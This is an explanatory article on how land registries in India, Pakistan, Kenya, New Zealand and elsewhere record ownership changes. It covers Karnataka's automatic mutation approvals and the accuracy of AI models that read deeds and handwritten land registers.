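# Automated land records: how registries make entries by machine, how the entries go wrong, and how owners can contest them

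## What is a land record, and when does an entry in it give someone a right?

A land record is an official account of who holds a piece of land, where it is and what claims other people have on it. Governments began keeping these records largely to tax land, and buyers, banks and courts came to rely on them. Over the past few decades, many governments have copied their paper registers into databases, and in some places software now starts or completes changes of holder that an official once had to decide. Most of this software is a plain database with fixed rules, and AI models play only a small part so far.

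How much a wrong entry harms someone depends first on the law governing the register. In some countries, the entry itself makes the named person the owner. In India and Pakistan it does not, but it still determines much of what that person can do with the land.

An Indian or Pakistani farm plot usually appears in three kinds of record. The government's record of rights lists each parcel's holder, its area and the claims on it. This record is called the jamabandi in Punjab and Bihar and the RTC in Karnataka. The standard form in the Punjab Revenue Department's *The Record of Rights*, the manual for Indian Punjab, has twelve columns, including ones for the owner, cultivator, field numbers, rent and land revenue due. The cadastral map is the official map of parcel boundaries, and the field numbers in the record of rights refer to it. A registrar, often in a different department, keeps copies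 of the deeds by which people sell, give or mortgage land.

These papers can conflict with one another and with the situation on the ground. In *The missing grammar of land governance*, Vivek Kumar Singh (2026), a former head of Bihar's land department, proposes that in any serious dispute an official should check the record, the map and who is in possession of the land, and be careful whenever these differ.

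### One sale, from deed to mutation

On 13 May 1965 Gajjan Singh and Baggu Singh sold a plot of 4 kanals 18 marlas (about six-tenths of an acre) at Muktsar, in Indian Punjab. The sale was still before the Supreme Court of India when Justice Mishra (2026) set out its history in *Bhag Singh (Dead) Thr. Mahant Kashmir ... vs Basant Kaur (Dead)*. The case is useful here because the buyer's side had a deed and a registration but never a mutation.

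A deed is the document in which the seller transfers the land. Under India's Transfer of Property Act of 1882, a sale of land worth 100 rupees or more needs a registered document, so the deed and its registration together transfer ownership, provided the seller owned the land.

In South Asia, a registrar records the deed and the public can search for it, a system called deed registration. The registrar checks the parties' identities, the seller's signature, and that the description is good enough to identify the property. The registrar does not check whether the seller owns the land. In the Muktsar sale, for example, the registrar accepted a deed for the whole plot, and the trial court later found that the two sellers had owned only half of it between them. Under title registration, which England and Australia use, the state registers the ownership, and a buyer looks up the owner's name instead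 of working back through old deeds.

Mutation is the change of the entry in the record of rights after a sale, an inheritance, a partition or a court order. The Punjab manual describes how this is done on paper. A memorandum of the registered deed goes to the revenue office, and a supervisor passes it to the patwari, the village record-keeper. The patwari enters a mutation case in a separate register and pencils its number beside the holding in the jamabandi. A revenue officer, an administrative official who decides such cases, then accepts or rejects the mutation. If the officer accepts it, the patwari goes over the pencil note in red ink, and the new name enters the next edition of the jamabandi. Until the officer passes an order, the old entry stands. In several places, software now opens the mutation case instead of the patwari. Under auto-approved mutation, it also accepts the mutation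 in place of the officer if nobody objects in time.

No mutation followed the deed at Muktsar. The record still showed Attar Singh in possession, rent-free, for religious purposes, though the buyers said he had died around 1961. In 1981 the buyer's successors sued for a declaration that they owned the plot. A religious establishment, the Dera Bhai Mastan Singh, replied that the original owners had dedicated the land to it long before the sale and that Attar Singh had held it on the Dera's behalf. Two courts agreed with the Dera, in 1983 and 1985. They relied mainly on the revenue entries, going back to the jamabandi of 1945–46, and counted the missing mutation against the buyers.

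The Dera's side appealed to the Supreme Court after a High Court judgment in 2011. Anjum (2026) reports in *Long Possession Alone Does Not Prove Adverse Possession, Hostile Intent Essential* that the Supreme Court judges held that long and uninterrupted possession is not enough for adverse possession, the rule by which someone who openly occupies another's land for long enough, against the owner's right, can become its owner. The suit was over a plot smaller than a football pitch and had begun forty-five years before the ruling.

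### Presumptive title, conclusive title and Kenya's mixture

India and Pakistan use presumptive title, which means that a record counts as correct until someone proves otherwise. In *Samiullah v. State of Bihar and Others* (2025), the Supreme Court of India held that a registered deed is a public record of a transaction and has some value as evidence, but is "never a conclusive proof of ownership". A buyer therefore has to search the chain of past deeds, sometimes going back thirty years or more, and can still lose to someone with a better claim. The Court estimated that property disputes make up 66% of civil cases in India and named presumptive title as the main contributor. It also asked the Law Commission, the government's law-reform adviser, to study a move to conclusive title.

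Under conclusive title, the register entry itself makes the named person the owner, and the state usually guarantees that title. Robert Torrens brought this model, which is named after him, into law in South Australia in 1858. In the New Zealand case *Frazer v Walker*, a wife forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of land they owned together. The lenders, who knew nothing of the forgery, registered the mortgage and later sold the land to a buyer, who also registered. In 1967 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, held that the buyer's title was good, so the husband lost the land even though he had signed nothing. Under presumptive title, the forged mortgage would have been worthless, and the lenders and the buyer would have borne the loss.

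England has a similar rule but leaves more room for correction. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, the person on the register is the legal owner even if the transfer behind the entry was invalid, but the registrar or a court can correct mistakes, and a person who suffers loss can claim compensation. The guarantee covers ownership but mostly not boundaries. The plan shows only the general position of a boundary unless someone has had the exact line formally determined.

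Kenya's system falls between the two. Its Land Registration Act of 2012 uses Torrens terms, and registration vests "absolute ownership" in the person named. But under the same Act, courts must treat the certificate of title as prima facie evidence, which stands unless it is rebutted. The title can be challenged if the holder took part in fraud or misrepresentation, or if the certificate was obtained illegally, through the wrong procedure or by a corrupt scheme. The second ground applies even if the present holder did nothing wrong. In 2023 Kenya's Supreme Court refused to protect a company that had bought land in Mombasa, because the original allocation of the land had been irregular. A Kenyan buyer may therefore have to defend a title much as an Indian buyer would, even though it looks like an Australian one.

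### Why a mutation does not make an owner

It is settled law in South Asian courts that mutation neither creates nor ends ownership. The Supreme Court of India's *Jitendra Singh v. The State of Madhya Pradesh & Ors* (2021) illustrates the rule. A man asked the revenue office to put 4.53 acres in his name under his grandmother's will. He applied on 9 August 2011, before she died on 27 August. A junior revenue officer still ordered the mutation, based only on the will. The woman's daughters appealed and won, a more senior official reversed that decision, and the High Court overturned the reversal.

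The Supreme Court left the High Court's order in place. It held that a mutation entry confers no right, title or interest and serves only a fiscal purpose. Anyone who claims land under a disputed will must first prove the claim in a civil court, and the record can then be changed to match the court's decision. The judges took the rule from *Balwant Singh v. Daulat Singh* (1997) and listed nine later rulings to the same effect. Pakistan's courts also apply the rule, and they expect whoever benefits from a mutation to prove the underlying sale or gift.

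The original purpose of the records helps explain the rule. British administrators surveyed fields and wrote down holders so that they could assess and collect land revenue. For that they needed a name, an area and a class of soil. It mattered little to them whether a brother had freely given up his share, or whether the deed behind a name was genuine, as long as somebody paid. The registration of deeds developed separately, under the Registration Act of 1908, and nobody merged the two systems. Officials also did not always keep the revenue records current. In a 2011 statute, Bihar's legislature acknowledged that local offices had failed to maintain the tenants' ledger, leaving out transfers and successions.

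The rule can frustrate claimants, but it also protects owners. In August 2026 the Supreme Court decided a dispute over family land that had belonged to Bhagwansingh, who left two sons, Ramprasad and Vasudev. According to LiveLaw, an Indian legal news service, a later revenue entry in another person's name had led to a ruling that the family had lost its title. The entry was based on a statement in which Ramprasad supposedly gave up his share. The heirs argued that the official had never properly established that Ramprasad was present or that his consent was genuine, according to RawLaw, a legal news blog. The Supreme Court restored their co-ownership of the 12.41 acres. Under a strict Torrens system, a registered transfer to an innocent buyer could have prevented them from recovering the land.

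### What the entry decides anyway

Few landholders follow this doctrine in practice. *Who Decides Who Owns Land?* (Shinde, 2026) suggests that a farmer in Maharashtra, if asked whether the land in the official extract is really his, would probably say yes, while a court would be more careful. The farmer's answer is reasonable, because most of the offices he deals with act on the extract.

Singh (2026), in *Bihar's silent land records revolution*, calls mutation-backed records the "de facto current title". Banks check them before approving loans, agencies consult them when paying compensation, and buyers, utilities and welfare offices also use them. Singh ran the department whose reforms he praises, so his praise calls for some caution, but his description of who uses the records fits the statutes and government schemes. India's 2013 land acquisition law includes among "land owners" any person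 whose name appears as owner in the authority's records. An heir whose name is missing can still claim compensation but has to establish an interest in the land, which a recorded holder's entry already does. PM-KISAN, the central government's cash scheme for farming families, began in 2019 with payments of 6,000 rupees a year and relied on state land records to establish who held land.

The entry can also decide whether a person can sell. In northern India and Pakistan, sellers have long proved their holding with a fard, an official extract from the record of rights. In October 2019, Bihar changed its registration rules so that a registrar could refuse a deed of sale or gift if the seller or donor had no proof of a jamabandi in their own name. The state wanted to stop people from selling land that was not theirs or selling the same land twice. The Patna High Court upheld the rule.

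The Supreme Court of India struck down the rule in November 2025. It held that Bihar's Inspector General of Registration had no power to make the rule, and that the rule was arbitrary because the state's surveys and mutations were "nowhere near completion". A lawyer for the challengers had told the judges that 80% of jamabandis in Bihar were still in the names of the present holders' ancestors, a figure the Court did not test. Singh reports that about 9.35 million of the 45.4 million digitised jamabandis reflect changes made through formal proceedings, and offers this as a sign that the records are being updated. Some of the other 36 million must be correct because the land has not changed hands or been divided, but after several generations of deaths and partitions it is hard to believe that most are.

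A wrong mutation does not take the land away from its true owner. In practice, though, the owner may find that no bank will lend against it, that compensation has gone to someone else, and that buyers stay away until a court has ruled.

### The presumption of correctness

Although "mutation is not title," the Punjab Land Revenue Act of 1887 required courts to presume that an entry in the record of rights is true until someone proves otherwise or an official lawfully replaces it. The provision survives in Indian Punjab, and Pakistan carried it into its Land Revenue Act of 1967.

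A presumption of this kind shifts the burden of proof to the person disputing the entry. Suppose two cousins claim a field and neither has good evidence. Without a presumption, whichever cousin sues loses for lack of proof. With one, the cousin named in the record only has to produce the extract. The other must find a deed, a witness or a family document strong enough to rebut the entry, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Finding such evidence gets harder the longer a wrong entry stands, because witnesses die and papers disappear. In the Muktsar case, the trial court held it against the buyers that they had not called one of the 1965 sellers to testify.

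The reach of the presumption is less settled than the courts' confident wording suggests. In *Balwant Singh* the Supreme Court said that mutation has no presumptive value on title. The Patna High Court, in the Bihar case, called a register entry "compelling evidence in favour of title" that better evidence could displace, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment on other grounds. *'Revenue Record Doesn't Confer Title'* (Mittal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court treated revenue entries as evidence of possession that cannot prove ownership where valid title documents are lacking. *Revenue Entry Not Set Aside By Competent Authority Can't Be Treated As* (Agrawal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Allahabad High Court held that a bare allegation is not enough to treat an entry as forged if no competent authority or court has cancelled or corrected it. One way to reconcile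 these rulings is to treat an entry as decent evidence of who occupies the land and weak evidence of who owns it, with the challenger having to disprove it in either case.

According to the Punjab Revenue Department, the presumption of truth attaches to the jamabandi, the record of rights, but not to the mutation register, where a change first appears. With paper records, a mistaken change therefore stayed in the mutation register for some time before it entered the next jamabandi and gained the presumption. After that, a revenue officer could generally no longer undo it with a fresh mutation, except for clerical errors and patent facts, and the person it harmed had to sue. Software that writes an accepted mutation straight into the record of rights could eliminate that interval.

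### Contestability

An owner in this position needs contestability, which is the practical ability to learn of an entry, see its basis, stop it and have it corrected. The ability has to be practical because a right of appeal is of little use to someone who finds out about the entry ten years late. Each of the four parts can fail while the others work, and paper registers were already weak on all of them.

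The Punjab manual lets the patwari open a mutation from the deed memorandum without consulting the buyer. It also says the officer need not hear the parties for clerical corrections, which can include changing an owner's recorded share from one-half to one-third. A co-owner could lose a sixth of a field in the record and learn of it only when asking for an extract.

An owner who learns of a change must be able to find out which deed, will or statement it rests on. In Punjab, the accepted mutation order stays with the jamabandi, but most of the supporting papers the office keeps are destroyed after five years. Bhagwansingh's heirs were arguing about this sort of evidence, a consent that Ramprasad had allegedly given.

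Stopping a change to the record means objecting before it takes effect, to somebody with the power to refuse it. A revenue officer's hearing offers that chance if the people affected know about it. The grandmother's daughters in Madhya Pradesh overturned the mutation, but only on appeal, after the first officer had ordered it.

Officials can correct a clerical error in a land record, but a dispute about ownership goes to a civil court. The heirs in Bhagwansingh's case filed their suit there in 2008 and won in 2026. The courts also had to consider whether the suit failed because it was filed too late or because the heirs had not specifically asked for cancellation of the mutation order, since a rightful owner can lose on either ground.

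## Which registry decisions do machines now make?

In the Madhya Pradesh dispute over a grandmother's will, a revenue officer ordered the mutation. Since late February 2026, most mutations in Karnataka have not needed an officer's order. The state's software changes the record of rights automatically, in many cases after a notice period for objections.

Karnataka reached this point in stages over about twenty-five years, and most other Indian states have stopped at an earlier stage. The steps below run from software that only stores papers to software that issues permissions.

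| Step | What the software does | What officials still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned record | Stores and finds images of old papers | Read the papers and decide everything | Karnataka's record rooms |
| Database | Holds current entries and refuses input that breaks its rules | Approve each change | Bhoomi, Karnataka's land record system, since 2000 |
| Auto-triggered mutation | Opens a mutation case after a registrar registers a deed | Decide the case | 17 Indian states |
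| Auto-approved mutation | Changes the entry if nobody objects in time | Decide the cases that draw an objection | Karnataka, for sales, gifts and inheritances, since 2026 |
| Automatic certificate or permission | Issues a document that people can act on | Handle excluded and disputed cases | Karnataka's deemed permission to take land out of farming, since 2026 |

All five steps follow fixed rules, such as checking a date, a flag or whether two fields match. AI is still at the planning stage here. Karnataka promised an "AI-enabled" version of its registration software in its 2026–27 budget, according to PropNewsTime's *Karnataka to launch AI-driven Kaveri 3.0 and GIS land stack* (2026).

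Machines that only scan land records make no registry decisions. Karnataka's record rooms are scanning and indexing old revenue files so that officials can search them by keyword. If someone asks for a deed from before 2004, staff find the paper, scan it and upload it, and the sub-registrar signs the copy electronically. These details come from the Indian Institute for Human Settlements' *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records*, a draft assessment of Karnataka for the central land department, with data up to late 2024.

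A database already makes some decisions by rejecting input. Karnataka's land records database, Bhoomi, holds 19.1 million records of rights naming 40.5 million owners, and since 2002 officials have been able to change a record only through it. When someone registers a sale of farmland, the registration software, Kaveri, takes the seller's name from Bhoomi, and nobody can type in another. A woman whose dead father is still the recorded holder therefore has to get the inheritance recorded before she can sell. This has nearly the same effect as the Bihar rule that the Supreme Court struck down in 2025, but in Karnataka the restriction is built into the software's form. Many families are in this position. Village officers linking land records to identity numbers reported that about 4.8 million of the recorded owners were dead.

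### Seventeen states that open the case by machine

India's central government has funded the computerisation of land records under its present national programme since 2008. By the end of January 2026, states had computerised 99.81% of the available records of rights and digitised 97.42% of the available cadastral maps, according to the Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj's *Implementation of Digital India Land Records Modernization Programme (DILRMP)* (2026). They had linked the records to the maps in 84.32% of villages, and 88.56% of sub-registrars' offices were connected electronically to the revenue offices. Seventeen states had auto-triggered mutation. These figures came from the Department of Land Resources, which runs the programme.

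The word "available" matters in the north-east, where communities hold much of the land under custom and individual records may not exist. Computerised records can also be wrong. Karnataka reports that it has computerised every rural record, yet when the institute's researchers surveyed 100 parcels in two villages, 25% of owners reported an error. In 11% of the parcels, the recorded ownership did not match the actual ownership, often because nobody had entered an inheritance. The researchers chose the villages with the revenue department and found parcels partly through referrals, so these percentages cannot be generalised to the whole state.

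Members of the parliamentary committee asked about such errors in February 2026. The department agreed to collect figures from each state on how many errors people had reported after computerisation, and the chairperson asked for a written reply within seven days. The committee's August report does not include these figures, so the national totals measure how much the states have digitised, but not how accurate the digitised records are.

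The department told the Standing Committee that auto-triggered mutation "merely automates initiation of mutation proceedings". State-law requirements for notice, verification, a chance to object or a hearing still apply. The committee then recommended that every state adopt the system so that registration "automatically results in mutation" without a separate application. That wording could mean that software only opens the case or that it also closes it, which makes a large difference to anyone who wants to object.

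Uttar Pradesh shows how easily automatic and auto-triggered mutation are confused. In October 2026 the state was planning "automatic property mutation after registration", according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt plans automatic property mutation after registration* (2026). Prokerala's *Deliberations held on unique property ID, Bhu-Aadhaar and Automatic Mutation System* describes the roadmap that the state's registration department presented in June, under which the mutation process would *begin* automatically once a registrar had registered the deed. On that description, Uttar Pradesh is planning auto-triggered mutation. The roadmap also proposes amending the Registration Act to require someone to verify the seller's ownership before registration. An amendment would supply the legal authority that Bihar's rule lacked, but the check would still depend on how complete the records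 are.

### Karnataka's eighth night

Karnataka has gone further than the department's assurance describes. People still receive notice and can object, but verification by an official is now optional, and a hearing is held only if someone objects.

A farmer who sells a whole plot starts at the sub-registrar's office, where staff take photographs and thumbprints and scan the deed. The sub-registrar signs the scan digitally and generates a J-slip, a type of data packet that Kaveri has sent to Bhoomi since 2006. The J-slip lists the village, the plot's survey number, the seller, the area sold and the buyers' names and addresses. Bhoomi then issues a notice, the parties receive a text message, and a village officer posts a paper copy of the notice in the village.

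The notice runs for seven days if the change has a registered deed, such as a sale or gift, and fifteen days if it doesn't, as with most inheritances. CourtBeat News' *Karnataka Implements Automatic Property Khata Transfer System* (2026) gives the shorter period as seven *working* days. Other accounts don't mention this, so an owner would want to confirm it.

Until 2026, a revenue inspector then had to approve the mutation with a thumbprint. Deccan Herald reports that, under a directive from Revenue Commissioner Meena Nagaraj, the software now approves it on the eighth night, or on the sixteenth if the longer notice applies. The state tested this in Mandya district for about a month before Revenue Minister Krishna Byre Gowda launched it statewide.

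Inspectors may still object during the notice period, and they can now log in from anywhere to do so instead of travelling to the taluk (sub-district) office. But they can no longer hold up a mutation by ignoring the file, because the new entry now replaces the old one even if they do nothing. This takes away an inspector's chance to demand a bribe for a signature, but it also means that an inspector's carelessness no longer delays a bad transfer.

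If an inspector or a member of the public objects, the automatic process stops and the case goes to the tahsildar, the revenue officer in charge of the taluk. According to the institute's evaluation, in 2024 members of the public had to object in person at a government office, and only the civil courts could resolve disputes over registered deeds. But CourtBeat News reports that people can object through the Bhoomi portal and that the tahsildar decides all disputed cases. If the tahsildar does now decide disputes over registered deeds, owners can get a decision faster, but that decision cannot finally settle who owns the land.

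Sales of part of a plot need more human work. The parties must get a sketch of the proposed division before they register the deed, and in the 2024 procedure a survey supervisor assigned the new plot number and checked the data. As reported, the directive removes only the inspector's approval, so surveyors presumably still do this work. Subdivisions accounted for about 350,000 mutations in 2023–24.

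### Why the state flagged its own land first

Before the statewide launch, the commissioner told district heads to have their tahsildars flag all government land and other restricted property within a week. When a plot carries a government-land flag, Kaveri blocks the sale and displays a warning. Without the flag, the software would process the plot like a private field, and the state, like anyone else, would have to notice the transfer and object within days.

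The state has more than 1.4 million plots to monitor, and its records of them have been poor. When the government granted land, Bhoomi did not link the new survey number to the old government one, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Inventory Management of Government land* (2018). Village officers have since reported about 340,000 entries that still name private owners for land the government now holds or has acquired. A former owner named in one of these entries could appear in Kaveri as a valid seller.

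In February 2024 Karnataka began sending village officers to visit, photograph and map its plots. By the end of July they had covered 293,258 plots, about a fifth of the total. South First's *What are Karnataka's 'Land Beat' and 'Aadhaar Seeding' initiatives* put Chikkaballapur, the leading district at the time, at 99.47%. An office can flag plots already on its list within a week, but finding plots missing from the list takes longer.

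Private owners get less protection of this kind. The record of rights shows a stay order from a revenue court, but not a case still waiting for one. So a family that has filed a case but has no stay also has to watch for the notice and object to it.

### When names or numbers do not match

Some mutations fail before any notice is issued. Under a 2006 circular, the revenue office may reject a J-slip if Bhoomi has no record for the plot, or if the seller is not a recorded owner, has no recorded area, or is selling more land than the record shows. Karnataka made Kaveri fetch the seller's name from Bhoomi largely to reduce these rejections.

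1acre's *How to Check Mutation Extract in Karnataka*, a guide on a property-listing site, says a mismatch in spelling or survey number format can still make a J-slip fail without anyone telling the buyer. The guide is a weak source because its estimate of 60 to 90 days for an ordinary mutation is far longer than the official averages, and the automatic name entry should prevent many of the spelling problems it describes. Its advice to check Bhoomi after a purchase is still sensible. If the mutation never opens, the seller remains the recorded holder, and Kaveri would fetch the seller's name again for a second sale of the same land.

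These checks only compare one piece of data with another. A forged deed in the recorded owner's name, with the right survey number and area, would pass all of them. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *How Karnataka's Automatic E-Mutation System Is Rewriting The Title-Due Diligence Chain* that faster updates may put fraudulent transactions into the records sooner. An owner who challenges the deed in court must also ask the revenue authorities to correct the entry, and the firm says it is unclear whether a court order against the registration would also stop the mutation.

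### How many changes no official sees

Karnataka processed about 2.5 million mutations in the year to March 2024, according to official figures in the institute's evaluation. About 1.8 million of them, or 72%, needed no notice, such as the recording of a mortgage, its release or a court order. The software began approving mutations of this kind in spring 2024. Deccan Herald's *Automatic mutation of RTCs begins in Karnataka today* (2024) reports that the minister announced the same percentage at the time. Most of these entries record something that a bank, court or government office has already done, so an inspector has little to judge.

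The 2026 change added the other 700,000, which needed notice. They include sales, gifts and partitions, in which one person's name replaces another's. The evaluation lists inheritance both among the mutations that need fifteen days' notice and among those that need none. A state budget speech reproduced by Taxonation excluded inheritance from the automatic approval of no-notice mutations, and according to accounts of the 2026 system, it needs fifteen days' notice. Without notice, a sister whose brother applies as the only heir would have no chance to object before the change.

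At the 2026 launch, the minister said the state received 247,000 applications a month, or about 3 million a year, and that nearly 70% already went through automatically, according to Asianet Newsable. He expected the share to rise to nearly 98%. The Realty Today, a trade publication, counts 3.51 million automatic transfers between April 2024 and February 2026, or about 1.8 million a year, which fits the official figures. The same article's total of 1 to 1.5 million applications a year cannot be right, because it is lower than the number of automatic transfers alone.

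The 98% was a forecast, and it would leave about 59,000 mutations a year for officials. Notice cases make up a little over a quarter of all mutations, so the forecast implies objections in at most about one in fourteen of them. A low rate of objections could mean that nearly all the deeds are sound, or that people harmed by unsound deeds never see the notices.

The reform saves about a day and a half on average, although the minister presented it as an answer to long delays after the notice period. According to the state's own monitoring unit, mutations since January 2024 had taken an average of 9.44 days with seven days' notice and 17.53 days with fifteen days' notice. They are now approved on the eighth or sixteenth night. Some applicants surely waited much longer than the average. The better argument for the reform is that an inspector who wants money can no longer choose whom to keep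 waiting.

### Certificates and permissions

Once the software approves a mutation, the new holder can download an extract signed by the server. CourtBeat News, which bases its account on the revenue department's announcements, reports that this extract has the same legal weight as one signed by hand. A bank may then lend on the basis of the extract even though no official has checked it.

Karnataka has also automated some of the approvals that owners need to use farmland for housing, industry or other purposes. The state's service guarantee allowed officials 120 working days to decide, but a notice of 20 April 2026 typically gives them thirty days, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Automated Land Conversion Under Karnataka Land Revenue* (2026). If the office has not acted by then, the system can treat the conversion as approved and generate the order, provided the application is complete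 and no law prevents the conversion. Land under dispute or a legal prohibition may not qualify, and zoning and environmental rules still apply.

In auto-approved mutation, the software takes silence from neighbours, relatives and inspectors to mean that nobody objects, whereas in deemed conversion the office's own failure to answer counts as consent. Deemed conversion is fair to applicants whom officials have kept waiting, but it relies on the database containing every restriction that an official would have looked up.

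One automatic decision can also set off another. A conversion order automatically updates the record of rights. Bhoomi then stops tracking the plot, and a village or city body is supposed to take over. In its evaluation, the institute found no link between Bhoomi and those bodies' records, and warned that this could let people sell the same land more than once on the edges of cities.

### New Zealand and Denmark

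New Zealand has let software complete registrations for much longer, and an entry in its register itself transfers ownership. Its system, Landonline, automatically registers simple transfers, mortgages and discharges submitted by a lawyer or licensed conveyancer. The practitioner must first certify that the client has authorised the transaction, that the client's identity has been confirmed and that the evidence is on file. Government staff handle more complicated dealings and audit practitioners' certificates afterwards. Nobody in the land office reviews an ordinary sale before it takes effect, but a named professional has checked it and can lose the right to practise over a false certificate. In Karnataka, the main safeguard after the sub-registrar confirms the parties' identities is the possibility that someone will object.

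Cases that software does not complete can face long delays, as happened in Denmark. In September 2009 the country made digital land registration compulsory and moved the work from local courts to a single office. The software registered applications that passed its checks and sent the rest to staff. Registrations that had taken days could now take months, and many homeowners paid higher interest while they waited. Søren Lauesen, a Danish software researcher, later concluded that the system had worked as intended, but that staff were overloaded because planners had been too optimistic about how fast people could work with screens that were hard to use.

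Karnataka's revenue courts were already busy before the software began approving sales. People filed 59,309 cases in 2021–22 and 115,370 in 2023–24, most of them about changes to the land records. The courts closed more cases than they received in 2023–24, but about 65,000 were still pending in late 2024, 12% of them for more than five years. If an owner objects within the seven days, the software does not approve the sale and the case goes to these courts.

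## What do AI models add, and how often are they wrong?

Karnataka's rule-based software checks dates, flags and matching fields, so it needs clean, typed data. Land offices also hold handwritten registers, long deeds, names in several spellings and aerial photographs, which fixed rules handle badly. Governments and researchers are trying AI models on this material to read old papers, match names between databases, trace field boundaries, flag transfers that look fraudulent and draft orders in disputes. The models' output is an estimate, and an office can learn how often it is wrong only by testing the models on records like its own.

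### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

One of the most detailed tests comes from California. Many older American deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a property. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records, and a 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has more than 24 million deeds. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Stanford-led team and the county searched 5.2 million pages of these deeds.

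Text-recognition software turns each scanned page into text. A language model, which the team had trained further on labelled deeds, then checks the text for racial covenants, and the system highlights any such passage on the scan. The recorder's staff review the result, and the county's lawyers must approve each redaction. The county keeps the original wording.

The team tested the model on 739 pages kept out of its training data. Every page the model flagged contained a racial covenant (a precision of 100%), and it found 99.4% of the pages that had one (its recall). A keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without a covenant. The model's full search found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants. It took six days and cost $258 in computing, while the team estimates that one person would have needed almost ten years.

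In live use, the model made mistakes that the test had missed. The county's test pages all dated from before the 1940s. In deeds from the 1960s and 1970s, the model flagged "fair housing" clauses, which forbid racial discrimination. The team filtered out clauses with that phrase, dropped flags with low confidence, and then checked a random sample of 200 remaining flags and found two wrong. The team had left out deeds from before 1902 because they were handwritten and it found no software that could read them well.

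The 200 live flags are better evidence than the perfect test score. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand pages of the county's real deeds, so the test had only about 220 pages that the model could flag wrongly. A model that makes no mistakes on 220 pages could still wrongly flag 1% of all pages without covenants. Across 5.2 million pages, that would be about 52,000 false flags, seven times the number of real finds. The live sample shows that the model did not make errors at that rate.

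Mistakes in this project also do owners little harm, because a covenant that the model misses has no legal force anyway, and a lawyer looks at whatever it flags. An error in a name, a share or a plot number can do much more damage.

### Reading handwritten registers

In Bangladesh, the record of rights consists of handwritten sheets called khatians, which list a holding's owners, their shares and the plot numbers. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in government use that drafts a typed version of each page. Because the records may not leave the office, the system runs there on one ordinary graphics card. The team, from the company AI Geolab, trained a small open model on about 130,000 pages that clerks had already typed up.

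On pages from villages outside the training data, the model scored 95.0% for register index pages and 96.8% for full khatians, averaged over the fields on a page. Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model tested, scored 78.7% and 81.2% when given two worked examples. Training on local records therefore made a small model much better at this job than a far larger general one.

Most of the remaining errors are single misread digits. In a sample of 200 index pages, the model got twelve khatian numbers wrong, eleven of them by one digit. A clerk can easily overlook such an error because the wrong number looks as plausible as the right one. A wrong digit in a plot number attaches the owner's land to someone else's record.

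The system uses the model's confidence to decide how carefully a person should check each page. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and a page gets only a quick check if all the probabilities in its fields are at least 99%. This covered 53% of the index pages, and 99.3% of those were completely correct. In five of the fifteen test villages, however, fewer than 99% of these pages were completely correct. If the overall rates held, about 3,700 of every million index pages would contain an error and get only a quick check.

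A second person approves every record. In a trial with four operators, checking drafts was about three times as fast as typing, and 59 of 60 checked index pages were fully correct, compared with 56 of 60 typed by hand. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether people who see hundreds of correct drafts a day stop looking closely, and the trial was too short to show this.

General models without such training have done far worse on these records. *KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 107 khatians from one village. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 25.8% on the rows of the ownership table. Most of the models were small or more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

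Part of the difficulty is how these records write shares. They divide a plot into sixteen *ana*, and each *ana* into smaller units, using special symbols for each unit. Even when the researchers typed out the symbols and explained the conversion rule, every model that gave numbers did worse than someone who always guessed the average share. If a sister owns four *ana* of a family plot and the software reads one, her recorded share falls from a quarter to a sixteenth.

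Urdu, the language of many land records in Pakistan's Punjab, is also hard for machines to read, because its Nastaliq script slopes diagonally and joins its letters. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) compared six systems on 2,465 handwritten lines, without training any of them on the task. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got about 17% of the characters wrong, and the worst, the widely used program Tesseract, got 72% wrong. The lines were sample sentences, so faded land registers would probably be harder to read.

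Software trained on the same collection of handwriting had reached error rates of 6% to 8% years earlier, according to *Urdu Katib Handwritten Dataset* (2026). Those rates may understate how often the software misreads new text, because the collection contains fewer than 900 different sentences, repeated many times, so the software may have seen the test sentences in training.

How a model fails also matters. Yaqoob and colleagues left one model out of their ranking that wrote fluent, grammatical Urdu unrelated to the image. In a land office, this is worse than gibberish because the clerk has no reason to suspect it. Claude Sonnet 5 returned a refusal for five lines that even a fluent reader found unusually hard, which at least prompts a person to check the page.

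Proofreading with a second model does not reliably fix the errors. In one test, a weaker model that received both the image and a better system's reading made 42% of the lines worse and 40% better.

A model's accuracy in one language is also a poor guide to its accuracy in another. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Aditya Pratap Singh (2026) tested ten systems on Hindi and found that GPT-5.5 did no better than an older text-recognition program, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 did much better. Faraz, Kolla and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* that their purpose-built model read key fields on nine types of Indian government document exactly right 89.8% of the time. An error rate of about one in ten is good enough for a draft but far too high for entries that nobody checks.

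In England and Wales, HM Land Registry uses AI to read local councils' records of land charges, which are restrictions such as planning conditions that bind later owners. The tool reads the scanned page, uses a language model to organise the text, and then refines the result with models built for the task, according to Apolitical's *How AI is being used to digitise property records*. The registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes the tool as "dramatically accelerating" the work. Missed charges matter more to a buyer than speed, because the buyer might learn of the restriction only after paying for the house.

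### Matching names

Once the names are typed, the office often has to match them with other databases, for example to link a plot to an identity number. The same person may appear in Hindi script in the land record and in Latin letters elsewhere, perhaps with an initial or a nickname. A matching model scores how likely two entries are to refer to the same person, and the office accepts pairs that score above a cut-off.

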